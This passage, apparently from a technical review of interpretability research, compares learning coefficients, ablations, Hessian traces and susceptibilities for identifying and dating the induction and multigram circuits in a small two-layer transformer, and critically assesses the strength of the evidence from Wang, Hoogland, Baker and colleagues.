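To sort the heads by learning coefficient, Wang and colleagues estimated each head's weight-refined learning coefficient at checkpoints throughout training, which gives one curve per head. They grouped the curves with K-means, an algorithm that assigns each curve to the nearest of $k$ average curves, recomputes the averages, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. They clustered the two layers separately, with only eight curves in each. They report in the main text that the clusters match the types of head.

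This holds in layer 1. With two clusters, the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7 separate from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering algorithms produce almost the same grouping. With four clusters, the multigram heads divide into three pairs. Heads 1:3 and 1:5, the layer's two Dyck heads, form one pair, 1:1 and 1:2 form another, and 1:0 and 1:4 form the third. Wang and colleagues do not find the distinction between the last two pairs obvious in the ablation examples, but they note that 1:1 and 1:2 both help predict the double spaces between sentences and what follows them.

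There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so a random split of that shape would isolate the induction heads one time in 28. There are 15 ways to divide the other six heads into pairs, and three of them put 1:3 with 1:5. The agreement on Dyck heads would therefore occur by chance one time in five, so it is much weaker evidence than the agreement on induction heads.

The clusters match the head types less closely in layer 0. With two clusters, one contains the previous-token heads, the current-token head 0:5 and the multigram head 0:0, and the other contains the remaining four multigram heads. With three, either 0:5 or 0:0 is in a cluster alone, depending on the algorithm. All of these clusterings separate 0:0 from the other multigram heads.

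This may be because the label describes 0:0 at the end of training, while the curve covers all of training. At about 8,500 steps, the head spread its attention over the single spaces in the preceding text, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head. Its ablation scores were also much higher than those of the other multigram heads until the last stage of training. For this head, the learning coefficient and ablation agree with each other better than either agrees with the label.

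Wang and colleagues clustered the heads by joining each head's curve on the Pile end to end with its curve on GitHub code, where induction heads stand out more. They chose the number of clusters by eye because the usual statistics for judging a clustering did not work well with so few curves. Standardising the curves before clustering made little difference. Shape-based K-means, which ignores differences in height, did best on the Pile curves alone, so the result does not depend entirely on the code data.

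The match is also easier to achieve because "multigram" is a leftover category, so the main result in layer 1 is that two induction heads develop differently from the rest. Wang and colleagues write that they could not have clustered the heads confidently from coefficients at the end of training alone. Baker and colleagues later grouped the same model's heads by susceptibility, without using the heads' training history.

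### Coefficients and memorised phrases

Some predictions take more information to store than others, which is the proposed reason that a head's coefficient depends on the kind of prediction it makes. An induction head applies one rule to any sequence that repeats, whereas a head that completes "years ago" and hundreds of similar phrases needs weights that encode each of them. If the coefficient measures how much information the weights hold, it should be higher for the second kind of head.

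Wang and colleagues tested this by counting the different pairs of opening and closing symbols, skip n-grams and n-grams among each multigram head's 1,000 tokens. In layer 1, heads with more of these patterns tended to have higher final coefficients. Jesse Hoogland, one of the paper's authors, said in episode 38.2 of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2024) that the coefficient correlates with something like memorisation, and mentioned similar results on other tasks. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports a related trend for whole models. In small transformers trained to carry out algorithms, the coefficient fell as the network learned more structured solutions, for example when its heads specialised.

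The count is a rough measure of memorisation. It cannot exceed 1,000, and it leaves out phrases on which the head helps only a little. There are also few kinds of bracket, and nearly all of 1:5's tokens involve them, so its count was almost certain to be low. Layer 1 has six multigram heads, two of them Dyck heads, so the trend among the others is based on only four points.

Even so, the count shows what kind of agreement to expect between the two families. It uses ablation to select the tokens but ignores the size of the deltas. Heads with a greater variety of patterns tend to have higher coefficients, but a head can matter a great deal for just one pattern. Suppose one head applies a single rule on 1% of tokens and lowers the loss there by 3, while another stores 300 phrases that also make up 1% of tokens and lowers the loss on them by 1. Ablating the first raises the average loss by 0.03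 and ablating the second raises it by 0.01, but the second head probably needs more information in its weights. A low coefficient therefore suggests that a head's algorithm is simple, but the network may still depend on that head.

### Two induction heads on code

The comparison of heads 1:6 and 1:7 is the best example of combining the two methods, because the learning coefficients suggested a hypothesis that could then be tested by ablation. At the end of training, these two induction heads have almost the same coefficient on the full training distribution, but 1:6 has a clearly higher one on GitHub code. The layer 1 multigram heads have much lower coefficients on GitHub code than the induction heads, as one would expect if many of the phrases they store are rare in code.

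Wang and colleagues inferred that head 1:6 had specialised in repetitions that are common in code. They compared the tokens whose predictions worsened most when each head was ablated. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation, special characters and structural repetition, while those for 1:7 were closer to ordinary prose. The GitHub curves also suggest that 1:7 formed first.

This supports the inference, but the evidence comes from reading only examples where the ablation had its largest effects. A more direct test would ablate each head on large samples of code and prose and compare the average drop in performance. This would show whether 1:6 matters more for code overall or only for a few code examples.

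The learning coefficient requires the trained weights to be a local minimum of the loss, and restricting the data also makes this less likely. Training minimises the loss on the full mixture, and the best weights for the mixture will usually not be the best for code alone. If the loss on code slopes downwards in some direction, the sampler drifts that way and the estimate falls. The gap between 1:6 and 1:7 could therefore come partly from a difference in slope, with 1:7 having more room to improve on code. The ablation examples make specialisation the more likely explanation, but they do not rule out a contribution from the slope.

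### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Wang and colleagues also computed ablation scores for every head across training and compared them with the learning coefficient curves. This comparison is fairer to ablation than the sorting by templates because both methods give one number per head at each checkpoint.

The ablation scores separate several of the same types of head. The scores of the previous-token heads rise while the induction heads are forming. The score of head 0:5 also rises, but it peaks in that period and then falls. Head 1:7 is easy to distinguish from the multigram heads. Head 1:6 is harder to distinguish from them, although its curve has a different shape. Both 1:6 and 0:5 stand out more clearly in the learning coefficient.

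The choice of ablation method made little difference to the shape of the curves. Zero ablation gave head 1:3 an early peak that the other two methods did not, and resample ablation made the rise and fall of 0:5 more pronounced. Wang and colleagues judged resample ablation best for distinguishing the types, but its advantage was small, so they used mean ablation in the rest of the paper. They also note that ablation generally takes less compute.

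At the end of training, the order of the heads by resample ablation is what the paper calls "very close" to their order by learning coefficient. Both are similar to the order by Hessian trace, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all directions. The paper gives no rank correlation. Taken at face value, the result means that the heads with simpler algorithms were also, on average, the ones whose removal affected the model less, which complicates the distinction between simplicity and importance.

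The settings of the estimator may account for some of this. Ji and colleagues give the formula for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here, a direction in which the loss has curvature $\kappa$ contributes

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{n\beta\kappa}{n\beta\kappa+\gamma}$$

to the estimate. A true count of constrained directions would give each of them one half, however shallow. Wang and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, so a direction reaches half of its full contribution only when its curvature is about 6.7. With a curvature of 1 it contributes 0.065, and with a curvature of 0.1 only 0.007. For shallow directions the contribution is nearly proportional to the curvature, just as it is in the Hessian trace.

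If many of a head's directions are shallow, its estimate will therefore behave much like a Hessian trace. A head whose weights have a steep effect on the loss is also likely to matter when ablated. The paper does not report the curvatures of individual heads, so it is unclear how much of the agreement comes from this. Repeating the estimates with a much larger $n\beta$ would help, provided the sampler still worked, because more directions would then count in full.

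The agreement in order is also based on scores averaged over all text. An induction head mainly affects predictions where a sequence repeats, so it can have a modest score on the whole dataset and still have a large effect on those tokens. Results from one small network don't establish that the order will be similar in others, which Ji and colleagues set out to test in Pythia-1B.

### Hessian and Fisher measures

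If curvature alone could separate the heads, there would be less reason to run a sampler. Wang and colleagues estimated the Hessian trace with a standard shortcut:

$$\mathrm{tr}(H) = \mathbb{E}[v^\top H v],$$

where each entry of the random vector $v$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The off-diagonal entries of $H$ cancel on average, which leaves the diagonal ones. A program can compute $Hv$ without ever storing $H$, so 50 random vectors were enough for a usable estimate, and the settings mattered little.

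The trace separates some of the same groups. In layer 0, head 0:5 stands apart because of its size, and the previous-token heads have longer plateaus than the multigram heads. In layer 1, the curve of 1:6 could be mistaken for that of a multigram head. The trace curves are also less stable, so it is often hard to tell whether a bump is a real peak or noise. The trace was too noisy to interpret on GitHub code. Wang and colleagues say their method may be at fault, since some earlier runs with less computing power gave less noisy curves.

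They tried two other measures on the whole model only. The trace of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, followed roughly the same course as the Hessian trace but with more noise, partly because it requires generating new text from the model at every checkpoint. The Hessian rank should in theory be closer to the learning coefficient, since half the rank is a lower bound on the learning coefficient. But measuring the rank requires a rule for how small a curvature counts as zero. The two rules they tried gave different curves, neither of which showed the known stages of training, and they call the result inconclusive.

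Wang and colleagues nevertheless claim, in the overview of their appendices, that the learning coefficient "consistently outperforms" all three. For individual heads, they compare it only with the Hessian trace. That comparison also somewhat favours the coefficient. They report that its settings needed careful tuning and those of the trace did not, and tuning a sampler until its curves look clear gives it an advantage over a largely untuned method.

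The partial agreement is still a useful check. The Hessian trace uses second derivatives at a single point, whereas SGLD uses first derivatives at many nearby points. An error in one is unlikely to occur in the other, so the groups found by both are probably not artefacts of the sampler.

### Other training runs

The three additional training runs are the best check on whether the clusters were tuned to one network. Wang and colleagues used the heads' curves to assign each new run's heads to the shape-based clusters from the original run. Most heads fell into the cluster that matched their type, even though the heads were in different positions and two of the runs had only one induction head. Scherlis often found one previous-token head and one induction head in Redwood's models, so having a single induction head is not unusual.

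In layer 0, the three-cluster version wrongly put a previous-token head in the current-token cluster in one run, and did not separate the current-token head from the rest in another. The distinction between induction and multigram heads in layer 1 is more consistent across runs. All four runs use the same architecture and training data, so they show that the result holds for different random initializations. A model with MLPs or many more layers could behave differently, because its heads may divide the work in ways that these few types do not describe.

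Researchers can group heads whose learning coefficients follow similar curves, but they still need ablation to find out which predictions the heads affect and so what each group does. In the interview with Filan, Hoogland said that other techniques could probably cluster the heads too, and that his team still relied on ablations to verify that heads in different layers work together.

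## When circuits form: developmental signals against interventions during training

Researchers can also use learning coefficient curves to estimate when a network changes. If the curve for a head changes direction at a certain step, some structure in the head's weights has probably started or finished forming around that step. Researchers can test this by ablating heads at checkpoints before and after the change. They need these checkpoints because ablation at the end of training only measures what the finished head does.

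### Stage boundaries at plateaus

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the published version of the paper that introduced the small transformer, estimated the coefficient of the whole network throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. With $n$ data samples, a region of weights with loss $L$ and learning coefficient $\lambda$ has a free energy of about

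$$nL + \lambda\log n,$$

and the posterior concentrates where this is lowest. Suppose one region has a loss 0.01 lower than another but a coefficient 10 higher. The posterior prefers the simpler region until $n$ reaches about 9,100, then switches to the more accurate one. Hoogland and colleagues expect training to move between regions in a similar way, with a brief pause at each. This is only an analogy, since gradient training is not Bayesian inference.

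To find the pauses, they fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and looked for checkpoints where its slope against the logarithm of the training step was zero. A curve that pauses partway up a rise may never become completely flat, so they also accepted points where the slope reached a minimum below a chosen tolerance. They point out that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance and the use of the logarithm. The logarithm affects only the points where the curve is nearly flat, because a slope of zero is zero on either scale. It makes the same rise per step count as ten times steeper at step 10,000 than at step 1,000.

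The rule gives five stages:

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in coefficient | What the network learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow the current one |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common n-grams; use of token positions |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
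| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No major change found |

The last column comes from separate measurements, most of which are not interventions:

| Measurement | Kind | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram score: distance of the predictions from the frequencies of token pairs | Behaviour | Lowest near step 900 |
| n-gram score: loss on common phrases relative to other text | Behaviour | Improves during LM2 |
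| Loss after setting the position codes to zero | Intervention | Rises above the normal loss from about step 900 |
| K-composition score: how strongly a head's keys read from what an earlier head writes | Weights | Starts to rise for the future induction heads near the start of LM2 |
| Previous-token score: attention to the token just before | Attention | Rises during LM3 and LM4 |
| Prefix-matching score: attention back to an earlier occurrence of the current token | Attention | Rises during LM4 |
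| In-context learning score: loss at token 500 minus loss at token 50 | Behaviour | Drops during LM4 |

Only the position codes were tested by intervention; the scores used to date the induction circuit measure attention, weights or behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues computed the two attention scores on random tokens, so these measure where a head attends when there is nothing meaningful to predict. A head can attend to the previous token before any later head uses the result. The in-context learning score drops whenever context improves predictions of late tokens more than early ones, regardless of which component is responsible. The alignment with LM3 and LM4 therefore shows that the coefficient changes at about the same time as attention and behaviour, but not which heads the behaviour depends on at that point.

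LM3 is also the least secure of the stages. The evidence for it is a fall of 1.57 in a coefficient that rises by about 58 over the whole run, and Hoogland and colleagues do not know what causes the fall. They found LM1 to LM4 in all five training runs they examined, but Wang and colleagues report that LM3 is missing from some of their runs. When Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient on other datasets, the fall flattened out on some and moved to between 5,500 and 8,000 steps on others. Because they had raised $n\beta$, they suspect that their estimator settings caused these differences, rather than the data. If so, changing the settings can move a stage boundary by a thousand steps.

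The Hessian trace of the whole network, another measure of the loss landscape, divides training somewhat differently. It marks the ends of LM1 and LM3 but does not separate LM2 from LM3. It also keeps rising after LM4, when the learning coefficient has nearly leveled off.

### Dating the two induction heads

The stages describe the whole network. Two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, form during stage LM4, which lasts 8,500 steps. Each head's learning coefficient on GitHub data has an inflection point and a peak, and both come several thousand steps later for 1:6 than for 1:7. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that 1:7 forms first.

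They checked the order by mean-ablating one head at each checkpoint and measuring how well the network could still use its context. With 1:7 ablated, any remaining benefit from induction has to come from 1:6, and the in-context learning score drops at about the time the GitHub coefficient of 1:6 peaks. With 1:6 ablated instead, the score drops earlier, around the peak for 1:7. They also estimated a joint coefficient by letting the weights of both heads vary at once, and it peaks when the intact network's score stops dropping.

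The architecture makes this ablation unusually easy to interpret. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 are in the same layer, so neither reads the other's output, and ablating 1:7 doesn't change the vector that 1:6 writes to the residual stream. The model also has no later layer that could compensate for a missing head.

The timing is less precise than the order. Wang and colleagues compare the curves by eye and give neither dates nor margins of error for the individual heads. They say that a head's peak coincides with the drop in the score, but the drop happens over a period of training, and for the two heads together the peak matches the end of that period. The order also comes from one training run. They could have repeated the comparison in only one of the three additional runs, because the other two didn't develop two induction heads.

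### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used the learning coefficients to find a circuit they had not known about. A single head can store a simple skip n-gram such as "prevent … from", but more complicated patterns may require heads in both layers. Wang and colleagues expected heads in the two layers to start working together around LM3, when the two-layer network stops behaving like a one-layer network.

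To look for it, they trained a one-layer transformer $M$ and used its predictions as the target in place of the tokens that actually came next. The loss on a text $x$ is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,w)\big),$$

the divergence between the predictions of the two networks. A head's coefficient on this loss should reflect how much its weights encode of the simple patterns that one layer is enough to predict.

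Early in training, these coefficients resemble the ones from real text. During LM3, they start to fall for the multigram heads in layer 0 and rise for the heads in layer 1. The layer-1 values also fall in LM5, but by much less. The fall in layer 0 was unexpected because ablations suggest that these heads mainly help with multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues proposed that the layer-0 heads stop handling some simple phrases and begin to supply information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

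The coefficients alone would be weak evidence for this. As with the coefficients on code, an estimate can also fall because the weights are not at a minimum of the new loss. That doesn't readily explain why layer 1's coefficient rises while layer 0's falls, but it makes the size of the fall hard to interpret.

Ablations at two checkpoints give more direct evidence of a change of role. At 8,500 steps, ablating head 0:7 mainly harms the completion of words such as "transient" and "transformation". By the end of training, these are no longer among the 1,000 tokens most affected by ablating it, and the ablation mainly affects the same kinds of bracket as 1:5. The model also shifts from using head 0:0 for the phrase "years ago" to using head 1:0, which had no apparent part in it at 8,500 steps.

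To find when the change happened, Wang and colleagues wrote synthetic sentences with nested and unnested parentheses. At checkpoints across training, they used path patching to remove only what the layer-0 multigram heads contribute through head 1:5. This increases the loss on nested parentheses, and the effect appears at about the time they had predicted. They had predicted a stage of training rather than a specific step, so the timing agrees only to within a stage.

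The unnested sentences are a control, since 1:5 should be able to match a single pair of brackets without help. During LM4, the patch also makes predictions on these sentences worse, but by the end of LM5 it has little effect on them. So the final circuit is fairly specific to nesting, but when the connection first matters, 1:5 seems to use it for simple brackets too. The patch removes the contribution of all five layer-0 multigram heads at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from 0:7.

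The K-composition scores between the multigram heads of the two layers fall during LM2 and rise together during LM4. This fits the path-patching result, but only path patching measures whether the prediction depends on the connection.

### Onset without learning coefficients

Olsson and colleagues (2022) dated the formation of induction heads without estimating learning coefficients. They reported that language models with more than one layer change abruptly early in training, which is visible as a bump in the loss. Induction heads form during this period, and in-context learning improves sharply. The shared timing is only a correlation, but when they altered the architecture in ways that affect whether and when induction heads can form, the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match. This experiment is better evidence about timing than their ablations of trained models.

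In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh and colleagues (2024) used a method called clamping to intervene during training. They controlled chosen activations throughout training and observed how the rest of the circuit developed. If the circuit forms much sooner when the experimenters supply one part, the slow development of that part was delaying it. They identified three subcircuits that each develop smoothly, and suggest that the interaction between them produces the seemingly sudden change in the loss.

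A made-up example shows how this can happen. Three subcircuits each improve steadily from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, and the benefit to the prediction is their product. At step 3,000, each subcircuit is 30% complete, but the benefit is under 3% of its final value. Each subcircuit is half complete at step 5,000, but the benefit doesn't reach half its final value until about step 7,900. A researcher who dates the circuit by its halfway point would therefore place it almost 3,000 steps earlier using an attention score that tracks one subcircuit than using an ablation that measures the loss.

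Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found something similar in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks. The loss of such a network often plateaus for a long time and then falls suddenly. Attention improves during the plateau, and intervening on attention makes the plateau considerably longer or shorter. Slow changes in attention therefore seem to determine, at least in part, when the loss falls in these models. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from Markov chains, where each token depends only on the one before. The networks first learned to use the frequencies of single tokens in the context and then switched rapidly to token pairs. The paper found evidence that the simpler solution delayed the better one. A network may thus have what it needs for a circuit some time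 before it comes to rely on that circuit.

In larger models, a head can form at a different point in training from the ability it supports. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracks several circuits through the training of Pythia models of different sizes. Whatever their size, the models tended to acquire a given ability fastest after a similar number of training tokens. In a circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence, individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed the same. In some circuits, the set of components changed substantially even late in training. If one head takes over from another, the learning coefficients and ablation scores of both may change while the network's behaviour does not.

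### Why the dates can differ

Two methods can date the same event differently. Suppose a head's contribution follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve that reaches 10% of its final value at step 9,800, 50% at step 12,000 and 90% at step 14,200. A researcher who looks for the first visible effect will date the head to about step 9,800, while one who waits until the curve is within 1% of its final value will date it to about step 16,600. These numbers are invented, but the 6,800-step gap between the two dates is nearly as long as LM4.

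A plateau in the learning coefficient usually marks the end of a change. Wang and colleagues interpret turning points in the coefficient as moments when some structure or behaviour finishes developing. This fits the joint peak, which coincides with the end of the drop in the in-context learning score. There will be a gap of thousands of steps between such a peak and the first rise of an ablation score, but this gap is not evidence against either method.

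Checkpoint spacing limits the precision further. If a researcher saves the network every 1,000 steps, no method can separate events that are 500 steps apart, and smoothing can merge two nearby turns into one. Hoogland and colleagues also reused the same random noise and the same order of data batches in the sampler at every checkpoint. This makes the curve smoother without changing its overall shape, but errors shared by all checkpoints will not show up as scatter, so a smooth curve can still give an inaccurate date.

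### What a fair test would need

Researchers should choose a rule for dating onset before they look at the curves, such as the first checkpoint at which a measure has covered half the distance between its starting and final values. They should apply the same rule to the learning coefficient and the ablation score, compute both on the same text, and record the dates from the coefficients before running any ablations. Repeating the sampler with different random seeds and settings would give each date a margin of error.

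The test should also include measures that take less compute. The prefix-matching score already gives a separate curve for each induction head, and K-composition needs only the weights. If either predicts the ablation dates as well as the learning coefficient does, there is little reason to run a sampler for this purpose. The learning coefficient's remaining advantage would be in finding circuits that nobody knows to look for, as with the multigram heads.

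Several training runs are necessary because agreement about order in a single run is weak evidence. Two unrelated methods would put 1:6 and 1:7 in the same order half the time, and would agree in all of five runs one time in 32. If only about half of all runs develop a pair of induction heads, getting five usable runs might take about ten.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) compares Pythia-14M models trained from different random seeds and finds that heads that attend to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints each time. If training follows much the same schedule in every run, two measures can repeatedly agree on when a circuit forms merely because both change on that schedule, so more runs would not fully solve the problem. A more convincing test would move the onset deliberately, by clamping part of the circuit or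 changing the training data, and check whether the turn in the learning coefficient and the first effect of ablation move by the same number of steps.

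## Recovering the induction circuit from susceptibilities

Learning coefficients separated the induction heads from the other heads only when researchers compared the heads' learning-coefficient curves over all of training. Baker and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for the induction circuit in the same small transformer using only the finished network. Susceptibilities make this possible because each head has a value for every token in context, which gives many values to compare between heads even at one checkpoint. If the heads of a circuit respond alike to the same tokens, they should form a group in the response matrix.

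### Three components

Baker and colleagues sampled 20,000 tokens in context from each of their datasets, most of which are parts of the Pile. They made a separate response matrix for each layer and standardised its eight columns so that heads with large values would not dominate.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of columns that varies most across the rows, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Each combination is called a component. It has a weight for each head, called a loading, and a value for each token, called a score.

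| Component | Variance, layer 0 | Variance, layer 1 | Heads | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | All alike | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Induction circuit against the rest | Induction patterns against word endings |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Dyck heads and some others | Closing brackets, among other patterns |

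To interpret the token side, Baker and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme scores and counted how many followed each of six patterns. Five are simple: word starts, word parts, word endings, spacing and closing brackets. The sixth, the induction pattern, is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text. The second token must follow the first at most 5% of the time in the Pile, and neither may be on a short list of very common tokens, such as a comma or "the". These conditions exclude most repetitions that the network could predict from the previous token alone.

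Baker and colleagues interpret the first component as word segmentation, since one of the first things the network must learn is where words begin and end.

A first component this large also means that the heads' values are nearly identical. If its loadings were exactly equal, the average correlation between two heads would be about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. That is surprising for heads that do such different things. The estimator may be partly responsible, because combining averages from two runs adds a pattern over tokens that all heads share. This pattern is high for tokens whose loss rises more than average when all the weights move. Word endings and repeated sequences are plausibly such tokens because the network predicts them well, which leaves their loss more room to rise, whereas it often already predicts the start of a new word poorly. Taking both averages from the run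 in which only the head's weights move would show how much of the first component remains.

### The heads of the induction circuit

The second component has positive loadings for heads 0:1, 0:4 and 0:5 in layer 0 and heads 1:6 and 1:7 in layer 1, and negative loadings for every other head. The five heads with positive loadings are exactly the induction circuit as Baker and colleagues define it.

They report the same match in the three additional training runs. Wang and colleagues had already found the circuit's heads in each of these:

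| Training run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit expresses induction patterns while the remaining heads suppress them, and that the roles reverse for word endings. This is true only relative to the first component. Suppose the first component adds 2 to every layer-0 head's value on some repeated token, and the second subtracts 0.5 from the three circuit heads and adds 0.3 to the other five. The circuit heads then have a value of 1.5 and the others 2.3. Positive values mean suppression in the paper's convention, so every head suppresses the token, but the circuit heads suppress it less.

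The measured values do seem to behave like this. *Patterning* reports that the heads' average susceptibilities to induction patterns are all positive before standardising and differ only in size. On patent text, Baker and colleagues found that the values for induction tokens are shifted upwards for the layer-1 multigram heads and, less strongly but still significantly, for the induction head 1:6. So a head that continues repeated sequences can be classed as suppressing them. The circuit shows up in the second component through differences between heads.

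### How strong the match is

A crude baseline, calculated here rather than taken from the paper, is to give each head a random sign. A layer's eight heads have 256 possible sign patterns, which give 128 splits because reversing every sign leaves the split unchanged. Only one split matches the layer's known division, so the chance of matching in both layers is about one in 16,000 if the layers are independent. The other three runs make luck even less likely. The heads also sit in different positions in each run, so nothing tied to a head's index can explain the match.

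Even if the split is not due to luck, it does not establish that susceptibilities are better at finding circuits than simpler measures. Principal component analysis finds the largest remaining difference between the heads, and these heads were already known to differ in where they attend, so any measurement sensitive to that difference might produce the same split. The attention scores for previous-token, current-token and induction heads identify the same heads and need only a few runs of the network on test sequences, whereas Baker and colleagues used 16 GPUs for 50 hours each to compute the per-token susceptibilities of the four networks.

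The target was also somewhat flexible. The textbook account of the induction circuit has a previous-token head and an induction head, but no current-token head. If the second component had selected only 0:1 and 0:4 in layer 0, that would also have counted as a success, which doubles the chance of a match in that layer to one in 64. However, the current-token head, 0:5, falls on the circuit's side in all four runs, which suggests that it is involved in induction. Path patching from 0:5 to the two induction heads would test this directly.

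Matching a known circuit is easier than finding an unknown one. Baker and colleagues knew which heads to look for, and they included induction patterns among the six patterns because earlier work had shown that they matter. Without that knowledge, they would still have seen five heads split off from the rest and could have read the tokens with extreme scores. *Patterning* shows such scores for an abstract about a rare enzyme. The most strongly negative stretches are the specialised biological terms, but only from their second appearance onwards. Most readers would probably guess that this component concerns repetition.

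The second component accounts for less than 2% of the variance in either layer, but this understates how much it distinguishes the heads. The first component barely distinguishes them, and the second accounts for 39% of the remaining variance in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1. Induction patterns are also a minority of tokens, so a difference between heads that is large only on those tokens contributes little to the total variance.

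A small component could still be unstable, so Baker and colleagues repeated the analysis on ten independent draws of 20,000 tokens per dataset. The loadings varied little, which rules out a chance effect of the tokens sampled, but not errors from SGLD. They write that the effect of the sampler's settings on susceptibilities is still poorly understood. The four training runs are better evidence against random SGLD errors, because such errors would not keep selecting the circuit's heads in networks where those heads are in different places.

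The susceptibilities also do better than the learning coefficients on head 0:0. Clustering the learning coefficient curves separated this multigram head from the other multigram heads in layer 0. In the second component of the susceptibilities, 0:0 is on the same side as those heads, which agrees with its label at the end of training.

These results concern which heads belong together. Susceptibilities and ablation can agree on that and still disagree about individual predictions. In the heads that Baker and colleagues checked, per-token susceptibilities were almost uncorrelated with ablation deltas.

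It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond this network. Baker and colleagues report computing susceptibilities for every attention head of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, for about \$2,000 and \$5,000 per checkpoint respectively. They do not expect principal component analysis alone to find interesting structure in models of that size, because such models respond to much more complicated patterns.

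### A second analysis that uses the training history

As a check, Baker and colleagues analyzed the same network again, using susceptibilities to whole datasets instead of single tokens, at 29 checkpoints from the start of training to the end. Each row of the new matrix is one dataset at one checkpoint, and each column is one of the sixteen heads. The first three components account for 85.78%, 10.76% and 1.63% of the variance.

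The first component again loads on all the heads. The second has strong negative loadings on the six multigram heads of layer 1 (1:0 to 1:5), which separates them from the induction heads. The induction heads load strongly on the third component. In layer 1, both analyses give the same two groups.

The circuit's layer-0 heads do not form a group. Head 0:5 loads strongly on the third component and 0:1 on the second, but 0:4 does not load strongly on either. Head 0:0 also loads on the third component, where it and 0:5 have the opposite sign to the induction heads. This pairing resembles the learning coefficient clusters, and the change in 0:0's role during training may explain both. But this analysis also puts both layers into one matrix, which alone could make the groups less distinct.

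Baker and colleagues describe the agreement as broad and call the analysis a non-trivial check. This is fair for layer 1, but for layer 0 the evidence for the circuit comes from the analysis of single tokens.

### Closing brackets

The third component matches the earlier labels less well. Closing brackets have clearly negative scores in both layers, and the five heads with positive loadings include all three of the network's Dyck heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5). Five heads picked at random from the sixteen would include all three one time in 56.

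Head 1:4 is another of the five, and its role is unclear. Ablations suggest that it helps with verb phrases such as "prevent … from" and with the slashes in web addresses. Baker and colleagues point out that one could see these as generalised brackets, since the first part of the pattern sets up an expectation that the second part fulfils. But many skip n-grams would then count as brackets too, which makes the label hard to refute. They also suggest that 1:4 might be among the five because of the component's other patterns, which differ more between the layers than those of the first two components. They claim only that the component seems somewhat related to the heads' known role in predicting brackets.

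### Watching induction tokens separate

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) followed the same structure through training. They sampled 260,000 tokens from 13 datasets and described each by its susceptibilities for all sixteen heads. They then mapped these sixteen-dimensional points with UMAP, a method that keeps close neighbours close, and coloured each token by its pattern.

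The induction tokens on the map are coloured using the same definition as before, which depends only on the text and on how common a pair of tokens is in the Pile. The map shows whether these tokens also have similar susceptibilities, but it does not identify them. The model may be able to predict some of them without the induction circuit. For example, a pair that is rare in general can be easy to predict from a longer memorised phrase, and the definition would still include it.

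At the end of training, the map is long and thin, and Wang and colleagues call it the "rainbow serpent". Its length corresponds to the first principal component and its thickness to the second. Induction tokens lie along one side and word endings along the other. At step 9,000, shortly after stage LM3 ends, the two groups are not yet separated. By step 17,500, shortly after LM4 ends, they are clearly separated and the serpent has thickened.

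These are the stages in which the previous-token and induction heads form. The average susceptibilities for induction patterns give a more detailed timeline. They are small and negative until about step 2,000, then rise slowly, and begin to rise rapidly some time before step 10,000. The slow rise starts at about the same time as the increase in K-composition between the previous-token and induction heads. The rapid rise comes near the beginning of LM4, when the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores change most. The susceptibilities thus seem to respond to both the gradual preparation of the circuit and its later use. The dates are approximate because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps or more apart.

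UMAP can produce misleading pictures because it distorts large distances and tends to make all regions look equally dense. Wang and colleagues varied the number of neighbours UMAP considers from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and kept only what appeared at every setting. They also checked the thickening without UMAP. Among induction tokens, the share of variance along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% between steps 9,000 and 17,500. The separation of induction tokens is therefore present in the susceptibilities themselves.

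The picture is much the same in the other three training runs. It also contains a group of spacing tokens that nobody had linked to a circuit.

This analysis recovers the circuit's heads less cleanly. With both layers in one matrix, the second component's loadings are mostly positive in layer 0 and mostly negative in layer 1. The circuit heads stand out only by comparison with others in their layer. The previous-token and current-token heads have the largest positive loadings in layer 0, and the induction heads have the least negative ones in layer 1. *Patterning* attributes the clean split to standardising each head's values, but analysing the layers separately is probably more important, because Wang and colleagues also standardised their values and still found signs that follow the layers. Someone who did not know the circuit might easily mistake the second component for a general difference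 between the layers.

### Training with fewer or more induction tokens

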